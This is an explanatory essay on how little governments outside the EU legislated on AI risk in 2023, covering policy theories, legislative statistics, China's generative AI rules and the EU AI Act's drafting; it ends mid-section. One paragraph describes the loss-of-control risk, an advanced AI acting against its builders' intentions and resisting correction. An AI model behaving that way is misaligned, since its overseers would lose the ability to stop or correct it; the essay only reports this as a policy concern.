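# Public and political inattention to AI risk outside the European Union in 2023

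## AI risk and how governments take up new problems

In 2023 the European Union (EU) was finishing the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) that it had been preparing since 2018. Most other governments had no comparable law in progress. Some talked about AI a great deal that year, and a few acted, mostly through guidance, voluntary commitments from companies, or orders that a president or ministry can issue without a new statute. Laws or regulations that a government can enforce with penalties were rare outside the EU, though China issued some for generative AI services that summer.

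AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI, ranging from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and fraud, to catastrophe. A government can take an interest in AI, for instance because it wants the industry and the jobs, without paying much attention to the risks. It can also worry about the risks without passing a law. The number of speeches that mention AI and the lack of a law are therefore both weak evidence of how much a government worries about the risks.

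### ChatGPT and GPT-4

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users typed a question or an instruction in ordinary language and got back fluent text, such as a letter, a summary or working computer code. By early February 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that could also take images as input.

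The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, describes how these systems are trained. A developer gives a model millions or billions of documents and trains it to predict, word by word, what comes next. The model starts by guessing at random and improves as it sees more text, without anyone writing rules for grammar or calculus into it. This stage, pre-training, takes the vast majority of the computing power. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller, carefully chosen data to bring its behaviour closer to what the company wants and users expect.

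Developers could forecast fairly well how much a bigger model would improve at predicting the next word, but not which practical abilities would come with that improvement. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4, released months later, scored around the human median. The UK government wrote that such capabilities had "appeared faster than we expected" and that the pace had also surprised forecasters and machine-learning experts. Politicians probably had a simpler reason for surprise as well, because anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT on a task such as writing a speech, whereas most people only read about earlier landmarks such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The same systems stated falsehoods with confidence and lost track during long tasks, so a minister who tried one in 2023 could have come away alarmed or unimpressed.

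In 2023, "frontier AI" became the common policy phrase for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose AI model" is the EU's legal term for a model that can do many different tasks and be built into many products, and "foundation model" means nearly the same.

### Present harms, misuse and loss of control

Present harms are those that AI already causes in ordinary use. For example, a model trained on biased data can repeat the bias when it sorts job applicants. The UK discussion paper's examples of "societal harms" also include misinformation and labour market disruption, so the category includes both harms that had plainly happened by 2023 and harms that people expected soon.

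Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. The typical case in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* is an attacker who uses AI to help with a biological attack or cyber-attack.

Loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm. An advanced AI system might act against the intentions of the people who built it, and they might be unable to stop or correct it. The UK officials reasoned that this could become a catastrophe only if AI systems gained some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. They called the danger "hypothetical and hotly disputed" in the same discussion paper, but also wrote that many experts thought it a real possibility and feared that the loss of control could be permanent.

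These categories overlap, because one sorts harms by date and the others by cause. Fraud with a cloned voice, for example, is both a present harm and misuse. Later classifications divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. The older division suits 2023 better, since governments divided the work that way. The British organisers of the November summit on AI safety focused it on misuse and loss of control, and pointed to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe for work on other harms. Two legislators could both have spent the year on AI risk and agreed on very little, if one worked on biased hiring software and the other on bioweapons.

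### Kingdon and the policy window

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how US federal policy gets made, based mainly on health and transport. In his account, three "streams" run more or less independently of each other. He rejected the orderly picture in which a government identifies a problem, officials work out the options and a politician picks the best one.

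In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem. There are many candidates, and policymakers "pay serious attention to only a fraction of them" (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*, quoting Kingdon's book). A disaster can push a problem up the list, but on a crowded agenda the effect tends not to last unless the disaster confirms a worry people already had.

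In the policy stream, researchers, civil servants, legislative staff and interest groups circulate proposals for years and trim them until they look workable and affordable. Many of these proposals were first meant to solve a different problem. In the politics stream, elections, swings in the national mood and pressure from organised groups give politicians a motive to act or take that motive away.

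A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon described advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

American drug law is a clear example. According to Clarke's *50 Years*, an official history from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), few people listened when Senator Estes Kefauver called for stricter control of medicines around 1960. Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, was refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors elsewhere prescribed widely for morning sickness. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of European children. By July 1962 Kefauver's bill was losing momentum. He alerted the press to the drug's effects to revive it,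 according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The public also learned that the manufacturer had given American doctors more than 2.5 million tablets while approval was pending. President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, about three months after Kefauver went to the press.

Until then, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected. The new law required it to prove the drug safe and effective and wait for approval. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, so the new one was not strictly a response to a failure of the old one. Kefauver had a bill, and he linked it to the thalidomide scandal.

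The theory's weakness is that, with hindsight, one can find three streams behind almost any law that passed. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, and say that few went into much depth or stayed faithful to Kingdon's concepts. The theory is most useful on timing, where it can be shown to be wrong. For AI, it is easy to check whether a worked-out proposal existed before attention arrived.

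### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

Kingdon studied the people who make policy. The American economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, had described the public. His claim was that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem stays unsolved, and that their interest follows a regular course:

1. A condition is bad and some experts are alarmed, but hardly anyone else has noticed.
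2. A dramatic event, or something else, causes sudden alarm, together with confidence that a quick solution exists.
3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, including what it would take from those who benefit from things as they are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The issue lingers, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that date from the excitement usually survive and keep working.

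Downs thought only some problems were likely to go this way. They hurt a minority (usually under 15 per cent of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting to watch.

His own example was pollution, and the polls partly support him. *Environment an enduring concern*, a late-1970s article from Resources for the Future, gives the figures. In 1965 the pollster George Gallup showed people ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most. Pollution came ninth, with 17 per cent. In late April 1970, just after Earth Day, it came second, with 53 per cent. By 1977 most people asked to name the country's biggest problem without prompting said the cost of living or unemployment, and pollution was rarely mentioned.

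But when pollsters asked about pollution directly, the share of Americans who called air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in late 1976. The collapse was in salience, the rank that people give an issue against other issues. Downs's cycle describes salience well but concern rather badly, and a poll about AI can measure either one.

The cycle matters to legislators because a government that starts drafting a law when the public becomes alarmed may still be drafting it when the public has lost interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's idea, found that government organisations are busiest during the peak of public concern or immediately after it.

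### Collingridge's dilemma

Downs's and Kingdon's ideas would apply to any public problem, but David Collingridge, a British scholar, wrote about technology in particular in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

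Collingridge's own example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the motor car. In 1908 changing its design or use would have been simple, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. People complained about dust instead. In Hansard (1906), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a member for Cheshire asked the government about the damage that dust from cars on country roads was doing to farmers. By the time the larger harms were obvious, millions of drivers and a large industry depended on the car as it was.

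People invoke the dilemma in arguments about regulation to urge either early action, before a technology becomes hard to change, or patience until the facts are known. Collingridge himself instead advised making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out wrong. Croy objects that early in a technology's development, nobody can estimate how hard corrections will be either, so the advice gives little help in a particular case. He also doubts that the dilemma's two options are the only ones, since most technologies allow some prediction some of the time.

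Experience since 1980 supports Croy on that last point. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes many successes in managing the dangers of new technology, especially where the harm comes by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. Regulation of cars did catch up, but after millions of polluting cars were on the road. The article's harder cases include "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". An AI model that can write code, give medical advice and imitate a politician seems to fit that description.

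### Four meanings of inattention

When people complain that governments ignored AI risk, they may mean any of four things.

Inattention to a problem may mean that nobody in authority has noticed the danger. The Cheshire complaint, for example, was about dust and not exhaust. Inattention may also mean that people have noticed the danger but rank it low, as Americans did with pollution in 1977. Information helps in the first case but may do nothing in the second.

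A government can also notice a danger and discuss it at length without legislating. The British government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023 and hosted the summit in November, but introduced no general AI bill. In the foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's later response to comments on the white paper, the minister said the approach had to stay agile because the technology was moving so fast.

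A legislature can be busy with a related problem. The UK's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023 after years of work, requires online platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and content that harms children. It does not set safety tests for developers of frontier models.

### Four explanations for the delay

| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
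| Legislators did not understand AI and its risks in time. | Basic errors in debates and hearings; earlier action where legislatures had technical advice; more bills as knowledge spread. |
| Governments knew enough to act and chose to wait, because early rules might be mistaken or costly. | Official papers that give reasons for waiting; guidance and monitoring in place of statutes; legislation promised for later. |
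| AI companies used their influence to delay or weaken binding rules. | Lobbying aimed at proposals with penalties; drafts that soften after contact with companies; voluntary commitments where binding rules stall. |
| Voters cared too little about AI, compared with other issues, to reward politicians for acting. | Polls with high worry and low salience; little about AI in election campaigns; more action from ministries and presidents than from legislatures. |

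More than one of these explanations can be true, and some evidence fits two of them. A minister who says "it is too early to legislate" may believe it or may be repeating a lobbyist's argument. Comparison with the EU helps to separate the explanations. Large AI companies lobbied in Brussels as well as in Washington, so lobbying alone cannot account for the difference between the EU and the United States. If European voters also ranked AI low among their concerns, low salience alone cannot account for it either.

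### Main events of 2023

- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- 29 March: The UK government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- 30 May: Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
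- 14 June: The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act.
- 21 July: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 15 August: China's interim rules on generative AI services take effect.
- 30 October: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November: The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December: EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act.

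## How much attention AI risk received in 2023

In early December 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over the AI Act, the *New York Times* published a long article on governments' struggle to keep up with AI. The *Deccan Herald*, an Indian newspaper, reprinted it. The reporters wrote that EU lawmakers had taken advice from thousands of experts over three years "when the topic was not even on the table in other countries".

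Those three years ended in April 2021, when the EU published its draft law, so the reporters were not describing 2023. Later in the article they wrote that nations had "moved swiftly" to deal with AI's dangers. In their examples, President Biden had issued an executive order, China had restricted some kinds of AI, Japan was drafting non-binding guidelines, and Britain had said that its existing laws were adequate. They also included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were putting government money into AI research, though that does little to address AI's dangers.

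### National AI strategies before the EU's draft law

Taken literally, the reporters' claim is wrong, because many governments outside the EU were working on AI before April 2021, at least to the extent of publishing a national strategy, which is a plan for how a country will develop and use the technology. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 75 such strategies by country and year. Canada published the first in March 2017, and China and Finland followed within months. The number of new strategies peaked at 24 in 2019, and 13 of those came from outside the EU, including from the United States, Japan, Russia and Sierra Leone. By the end of 2020, 47 governments had a strategy, 25 of them outside the EU.

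But a strategy commits a government to very little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that strategies show what a government intends, not what it has done. Many strategies also seem to have treated AI mainly as an industry to promote. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes China's July 2017 plan as mostly meant to encourage AI, although the plan also set a rough timetable for writing AI regulations up to 2030.

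Stanford HAI sorted laws by purpose, though not the strategies. Its coders called a law "expansive" if it built up a country's AI capacity, for example by setting up public supercomputers, and "restrictive" if it limited how people could use AI, for example in facial recognition. They found 18 expansive laws and 2 restrictive ones from 2017 to 2019 in the 128 countries they searched. If the few legislatures that dealt with AI in those years mostly wanted more of it, the strategies were probably mostly expansive too.

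It would be fairer to say that few governments outside the EU were preparing rules on AI's risks before 2021, though even then China was an exception. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), Chinese officials worked between 2017 and 2020 on how to control recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, and deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio. In December 2020, four months before the EU published its draft AI rules, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for measures on both.

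### Mentions, bills and laws

The most convenient figures for 2023 come from Stanford HAI's AI Index. Stanford HAI searched the records of 80 national legislatures and the laws of 128 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. The witness figures below come from the index's 2026 edition and the rest from its 2024 edition.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
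| AI-related laws passed, 128 countries | 39 | 28 |
| Laws mainly about AI, same countries | 4 | 2 |
| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI-related bills proposed in US state legislatures | 61 | 150 |
| US federal regulations that mention AI | 16 | 25 |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 |

Mentions of AI rose by 74 per cent in a year. The UK had the most, with 405, followed by the United States with 240 and Australia with 227. These three countries, all outside the EU, accounted for two-fifths of the world total. Mentions were not a good guide to legislation, because the UK government had not introduced a general AI bill in 2023 even though the UK had the most mentions.

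Legislatures also varied widely in how much they discussed AI. In 32 of the 80 countries, the researchers found no mention of it. Some of these zeros may be due to poor search tools, since some databases allowed searches only of titles, but it seems unlikely that this explains all of them. These 32 legislatures are the best evidence of plain inattention in these figures.

The number of laws mentioning AI fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, mostly because fewer laws mentioned it only in passing. Stanford HAI's coders graded each law by how far it dealt with AI. A low grade meant a passing mention, as in an American spending act for 2019 that encouraged agencies to consider training workers in fields such as cybersecurity and AI. Laws with a low grade fell from 18 to 8, while those that dealt with AI more fully fell only from 21 to 20. Legislatures talked about AI far more in 2023 than in 2022,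 but passed about as few laws that dealt with it in any depth.

Twelve of the 28 laws came from outside the EU. South Korea and the UK passed three each, Argentina two, and Andorra, Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States one each. Across all the countries, coders marked 13 laws as expansive and 8 as restrictive (a law could be both). Stanford HAI sees a shift towards restriction, which is fair given that the count in the late 2010s was 18 expansive to 2 restrictive. But the number of restrictive laws had grown by only one a year since 2020.

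Members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills that mentioned AI and passed one. Many members openly admitted that they barely understood the technology, which may be one reason why only one passed. State legislatures passed 38 of the 150 such bills proposed, including seven in California and five in Virginia.

The number of bills also says little about what was in them. Stanford HAI's steering committee put eight federal bills on its timeline of the year's most significant AI policy events:

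- The AI for National Security Act would have made clear that the Defense Department could buy AI-based security tools.
- The AI Leadership Training Act would have trained federal managers in AI.
- The CREATE AI Act would have given researchers access to public computing power and data.
- The Jobs of the Future Act would have paid for a study of AI's effects on workers.
- The Outbound Investment Transparency Act would have tracked American investment in sensitive technologies in China.
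- The National AI Commission Act would have set up a commission to work out a regulatory framework.
- The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act would have told health officials to assess whether AI could help someone make a harmful biological agent.
- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates.

Only the elections bill would have prohibited a particular use of AI. The biosecurity bill, the one most clearly about misuse, would have required an assessment. None of the eight would have required a developer to test a frontier model before release. If the committee considered these eight the most significant, the other 170 or so bills probably contain little regulation of frontier AI.

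Federal agencies can make binding rules without a new statute. The number of their regulations that mention AI rose from 16 to 25, and four of the 25 were wholly about AI. One was a Copyright Office statement on how to register works that contain AI-generated material, which has little to do with safety.

Hearings are perhaps the best sign that Congress was paying attention to AI, since it has to choose a topic, invite witnesses and listen to them. The number of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 18 to 131 in one year. Companies sent many of them, so the increase does not prove that members were hearing mostly about risk.

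### One speech in 94

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) measures the share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI. It covers 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, excluding procedural remarks. In 2023, 1.06 per cent of the speeches, or about one in 94, matched its search terms for AI. The share was 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026.

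Even that number is probably too high. Chueri and Törnberg wanted to study what politicians say about AI and work, a rare subject, so they searched broadly, using dictionaries that covered automation and related algorithmic technologies as well as AI. The search could therefore include speeches about automatic passport gates or social media algorithms. They reasoned that they could remove irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any they had missed.

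The broad search returned 19,411 speeches, from which a language model selected 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Its relevance classifications matched a researcher's for 98 per cent of the 538 speeches that both had coded. The other 14,000 or so included both speeches about AI in general and speeches that had little to do with AI. Chueri and Törnberg had no need to separate these two groups, so the true share of speeches about AI in 2023 is probably below one in 94, by an unknown amount.

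The 1.06 per cent figure is also an imperfect guide to countries outside the EU, because it combines all 33 parliaments, 17 of which belong to EU members. The study covers only debate in the main chamber of the lower house (or of the only house), not in committees. It therefore excludes Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, probably the best-known parliamentary event on AI that year.

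One in 94 is hard to call low without a matching share for housing or defence. AI was competing with every other subject a parliament deals with, and most of those have ministries, budgets and voters who care about them. About one per cent could even be a lot for a technology that most members had probably not tried before ChatGPT. But it is low if AI risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the signatories of the extinction statement held that May.

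### Mentions of AI and mentions of its risks

Counts of AI mentions include ministers praising a local AI start-up as well as members asking about human extinction. Many mentions are routine, as American committee reports show. House and Senate committees mentioned AI 48 times in their reports in 2023, and a third of those mentions came from the two appropriations committees, which decide how much money agencies get.

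Chueri and Törnberg come closer to measuring concern because they recorded whether speakers presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, but they did so only for speeches about AI and work. Over the whole period to April 2026, about half of the threat content in those speeches concerned lost jobs and incomes. Another 15 per cent concerned falling behind in the AI economy, which is a worry about having too little AI. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 per cent were for investment in AI or help in adopting it, and 22 per cent were for regulation or restriction. The largest share of the regulatory proposals concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media.

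Neither Stanford HAI nor Chueri and Törnberg counted how often legislators mentioned extinction, loss of control or the safety of frontier models. Their figures therefore give only an upper limit on attention to AI risk. If one speech in 94 touched on AI or something like it, the share that touched on catastrophic risk must have been smaller, possibly much smaller.

The counts also differ between editions of the same report. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives 1,557 mentions for 2023, while the 2024 edition gave 2,175. The number of countries covered fell from 80 to 75. A net loss of five countries seems too small to explain a drop of 618 mentions unless some of the dropped countries had very high counts, so something else may also have changed.

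Counts of AI-related laws also differ between editions. The 2024 edition counts eight passed in the UK between 2016 and 2023, while the 2026 edition, which covers only the G20 countries and uses a different database, counts six between 2016 and 2025. Comparisons are reasonably safe only within one edition, and each comparison of 2022 with 2023 above uses a single edition.

Stanford HAI also searched only for "artificial intelligence", so it would have missed a debate on ChatGPT or facial recognition in which nobody used the full phrase. For China, it could search only one document a year, the premier's report to the National People's Congress, because the congress does not publish full proceedings. China's rank by number of mentions is therefore meaningless.

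### The case that 2023 was a turning point

Governments were not necessarily ignoring AI, however. In *The Year Policymakers Woke Up to AI*, published in *Foreign Policy* in December 2023, the journalist Rishi Iyengar (2023) argued that policymakers had begun to pay attention, and wrote that several national and international efforts at regulation had come together within a few months.

The strongest argument that AI risk received attention in 2023 is how quickly the political response grew. Jack Clark, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, had been going to Washington for years to explain AI to lawmakers, and usually only a few congressional aides turned up. After ChatGPT was released, members and aides packed his talks. "Everyone has sort of woken up en masse to this technology," he said in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The White House obtained its first safety commitments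 from AI companies in July, and Biden signed his executive order on AI in October. By early November, Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, had endorsed a joint declaration on AI safety.

Defenders of this view can also say that counting speeches is a poor way to measure political attention. In Kingdon's account, a subject can reach the government's agenda through officials and advisers well before parliament debates it much. A prime minister who spends a week on AI has probably done more for the issue than fifty backbenchers who each mention it once.

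Interest in AI lasted beyond 2023, whereas Downs's issue-attention cycle would suggest a decline. Congressional committees still heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, and AI's share of parliamentary speech was higher in early 2026 than in 2023.

All this is good evidence of growing attention to AI, but weaker evidence of attention to its risks. Iyengar describes a discussion that began with competition between companies and soon widened to geopolitics, including which countries were best placed to benefit. A government can pay close attention to that question and still regard safety rules as a handicap. The attention was also concentrated in a few capitals. Eight countries, including Benin, Iraq and Rwanda, published their first national AI strategy in 2023, six years after Canada did.

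The joint declaration and the British institute are stronger evidence of attention to AI risk, since both were explicitly about safety. They show that some governments took the dangers of frontier AI seriously by November, regardless of what their legislatures were doing. But neither imposed binding rules, and the companies' commitments were voluntary.

### China's binding rules

China is the clearest exception outside the EU and brought two sets of binding AI rules into force in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, led the work on both.

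The rules that took effect on 10 January cover "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Face-swap videos had first drawn officials' attention to the subject. According to Sheehan, the technology company Tencent popularised the phrase "deep synthesis" as a milder alternative to "deepfakes". The regulator and two ministries signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

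The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) include programs that answer questions and write text, so on paper they already covered chatbots. But they were written with fake faces and voices in mind, and the regulator soon decided they were not enough. It published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and final ones in July. The final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out.

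| Concern | Deep synthesis rules (January) | Generative AI measures (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Mark all generated content; add a visible label where it could mislead the public; do not spread fake news | Label images and video as the January rules require; take steps to make output more accurate |
| Misuse of a person's face or voice | Prompt users to tell the person and get consent | Respect rights over image, reputation and privacy |
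| Discrimination | No specific duty | Take effective measures against it when choosing data and designing and training models |
| Personal data | Follow data protection rules in training | Get consent or another legal basis for training data; keep users' inputs confidential; collect no more than necessary |
| Children | No specific duty | Prevent over-reliance and addiction |
| Political content | Keep to the "correct political direction"; review inputs and outputs; check users' real identities | Uphold "Core Socialist Values"; stop and report illegal content; retrain or otherwise correct the model |

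Both sets of rules also require providers of services that can sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. The algorithm register dates from China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. The regulator acted quickly partly because it already had a register, an assessment procedure and staff who had used them, so in Kingdon's terms much of the proposal was ready when the problem arose. It also did not need a vote in a legislature.

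The final measures were softer than the April draft. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data and output were true and accurate, a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. The August version requires them to take effective steps to improve the quality and accuracy of training data. A new clause exempts companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

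Regulators can enforce these obligations by issuing warnings, ordering corrections and suspending services, and they can have foreign services that break the rules blocked. European and American legislators were also worried about several of the harms on the list, such as discrimination, fraud and the theft of someone's likeness.

Much of the rest concerns the party's control of information, which Sheehan calls a central goal of all of China's AI rules up to that point. A ban on content that harms the nation's image, for example, protects the government. China is still an example of attention to AI risk, because labels on deepfakes protect ordinary people from fraud whatever the party's reasons for requiring them. But a large part of its attention went to content that few people outside China would count as an AI risk.

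The August measures do not mention loss of control, or biological or cyber attacks. They apply to companies that offer a service to the public, regardless of how capable the model is. If a laboratory kept its model to itself, the measures would not require it to test the model for dangerous abilities, even if it were the most powerful in the country. No other major government required safety tests for such models in August 2023 either.

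International counts of legislation include almost none of this, because Stanford HAI counts laws passed by national legislatures, and government agencies issued both sets of rules. The 2026 edition lists one AI-related law for China from 2016 to 2025, the same number as for Argentina, Canada and India.

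## How the European Union came to have a draft law, and what it left out

China's internet regulator could issue its AI rules without a vote in a legislature, but an EU law like the AI Act needs more people to agree. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the draft. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member governments, each amend it and then negotiate a single text. The AI Act took three years to prepare and more than two and a half more to amend and negotiate. The process was slow enough that the text could still be changed when ChatGPT appeared.

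### From expert group to draft law

In mid-2018, 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers met in a Brussels hotel to advise EU officials on AI, which was then in the news for driverless cars and facial recognition. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who coordinated the group, described its discussions in the article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The members debated whether Europe already had enough rules and what ethics guidelines might contain. They came to see gaps in the law and wondered what would happen if people ignored the guidelines.

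The group published its guidelines in 2019, after revising them in response to more than 500 comments. It also published 33 recommendations that year, including a call for more oversight of AI tools that could harm individuals or society. Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, had promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI. A team of ten began turning the group's ideas into a draft law.

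The European Commission first consulted the public on its ideas in a white paper of February 2020. It received 1,215 responses, 352 of them from companies and business associations, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft law. A large majority of respondents thought that existing law had gaps or that new legislation was needed, though several warned against overregulation. People who answer a consultation on AI are unusually interested in it, so the responses are weak evidence of what Europeans in general wanted. They do suggest that few organised groups opposed the idea of a law at that stage.

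Parliament also wanted AI regulated. One of its committees held nearly 50 hearings and meetings on AI's effects in areas from cybersecurity to agriculture. In October 2020 Parliament passed a resolution that included the full text of a regulation it wanted the Commission to propose. The same month, the heads of the member governments asked the Commission to define clearly which uses of AI were high-risk.

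Commission officials compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. They chose binding requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The internal board that checks the evidence behind Commission proposals gave the officials' supporting study a negative opinion, then approved a revised version in March 2021. The Commission published the draft law on 21 April 2021. In Kingdon's terms, the EU had a worked-out proposal 19 months before ChatGPT's release opened the policy window, although officials had written it to address a different problem.

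### Rules for uses

In 2020 European policymakers decided to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, because they thought AI was neither good nor bad in itself. They took their method from EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. A manufacturer states what a product is for, checks it against the requirements for that purpose and then sells it. The draft AI Act applied this method to software, so a system's category depended mainly on its "intended purpose".

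| Category | Duties in the 2021 draft | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | No sale or use | Harmful subliminal manipulation; social scoring by governments; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| High-risk | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | Software that screens job applicants, marks exams or rates people's credit; AI safety components in machinery |
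| Transparency | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Chatbots; emotion recognition; deepfakes |
| Minimal | None, though companies could adopt a voluntary code | Spam filters; AI in video games |

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the top five. The draft allowed the company to sell it, because the software does nothing on the prohibited list, such as manipulating people. But the software counted as high-risk, because an annex listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, and the entry on recruitment specifically mentioned "screening or filtering applications". *Recital 57* of the final Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that such systems can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

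Before selling the software, the company would have had to use suitable training data, document how the system worked, keep records, give employers clear information and make sure a person could oversee the results. The system would also have had to be accurate, robust and secure. The company would have checked all this itself, since the draft required an outside assessor for only one kind of system on the list, remote biometric identification. It would then have had to register the software in a public EU database, monitor how it performed and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking the rules ran up to 30 million euros or 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was larger.

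If the company had added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, it would also have had to tell them that they were talking to a machine. It would have had no duties for a spam filter on the recruiter's inbox.

The final Act kept this scheme and added exceptions for minor tasks. In current guidance, the European Commission treats a CV-ranking tool as high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it, because the ranking is a main input to the decision. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt. A tool that helps applicants tailor their CVs falls outside the category because the applicant uses it, not the employer.

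### Why ChatGPT did not fit

A chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single intended purpose. One user asks it for a poem, another for computer code, and a recruiter might paste in 50 CVs and ask which are best. The annex listed specific purposes, and responding to any kind of request was not one of them. Under the 2021 draft, OpenAI's main duty would have been to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine, which ChatGPT's users already knew. *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation* (Benizri, Evers and colleagues, 2023) gave chatbots as its example of a system with only this duty.

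The draft let the Commission extend the list later, but only by adding uses within the eight areas it had already chosen. The Commission had also limited the list to systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". That limit is sensible for a product safety law, but it excluded most of what worries people about frontier AI.

The gap could have hurt European companies as well. If a small firm had built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, the firm would have taken on all the high-risk duties because it had given the model a purpose. These included duties on training data that only OpenAI could inspect, while OpenAI itself would have had almost no duties. *A law for foundation models*, an analysis published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2023, describes this problem and compares the models to digital plasticine, which buyers can mould into almost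 any product. It traces the problem to 2019 and 2020, when officials prepared the draft. Foundation models were still a niche then, and a method that had worked for toasters and toys looked reasonable.

At least one adviser to the Commission had objected. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that officials sent him a draft and he returned 20 pages of comments. He complained that "anything not on their list of high-risk applications would not count", and that the list left out ChatGPT and most other AI systems. Russell was speaking in 2023, and ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission wrote its draft, so he cannot have named it at the time. But it was already foreseeable in 2021 that a list of uses would not cover a system without a fixed use.

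Officials in the Council noticed the gap, and they first responded by making it explicit. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated amendments on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before the release of ChatGPT. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) contains a new article on "general purpose AI systems". Under this article, such systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and selling or using one should not trigger any of its requirements. If legislators had adopted that text, the AI Act would have exempted the category of systems that includes ChatGPT.

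### The repair, 2022–2023

By the end of 2022 the member governments had changed their minds. The Council adopted its position on 6 December, six days after the release of ChatGPT, which was too soon for the chatbot to have caused the change. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI that could become part of a high-risk system. But the Commission would first have to consult, study the effects and write a further legal act specifying how the requirements applied.

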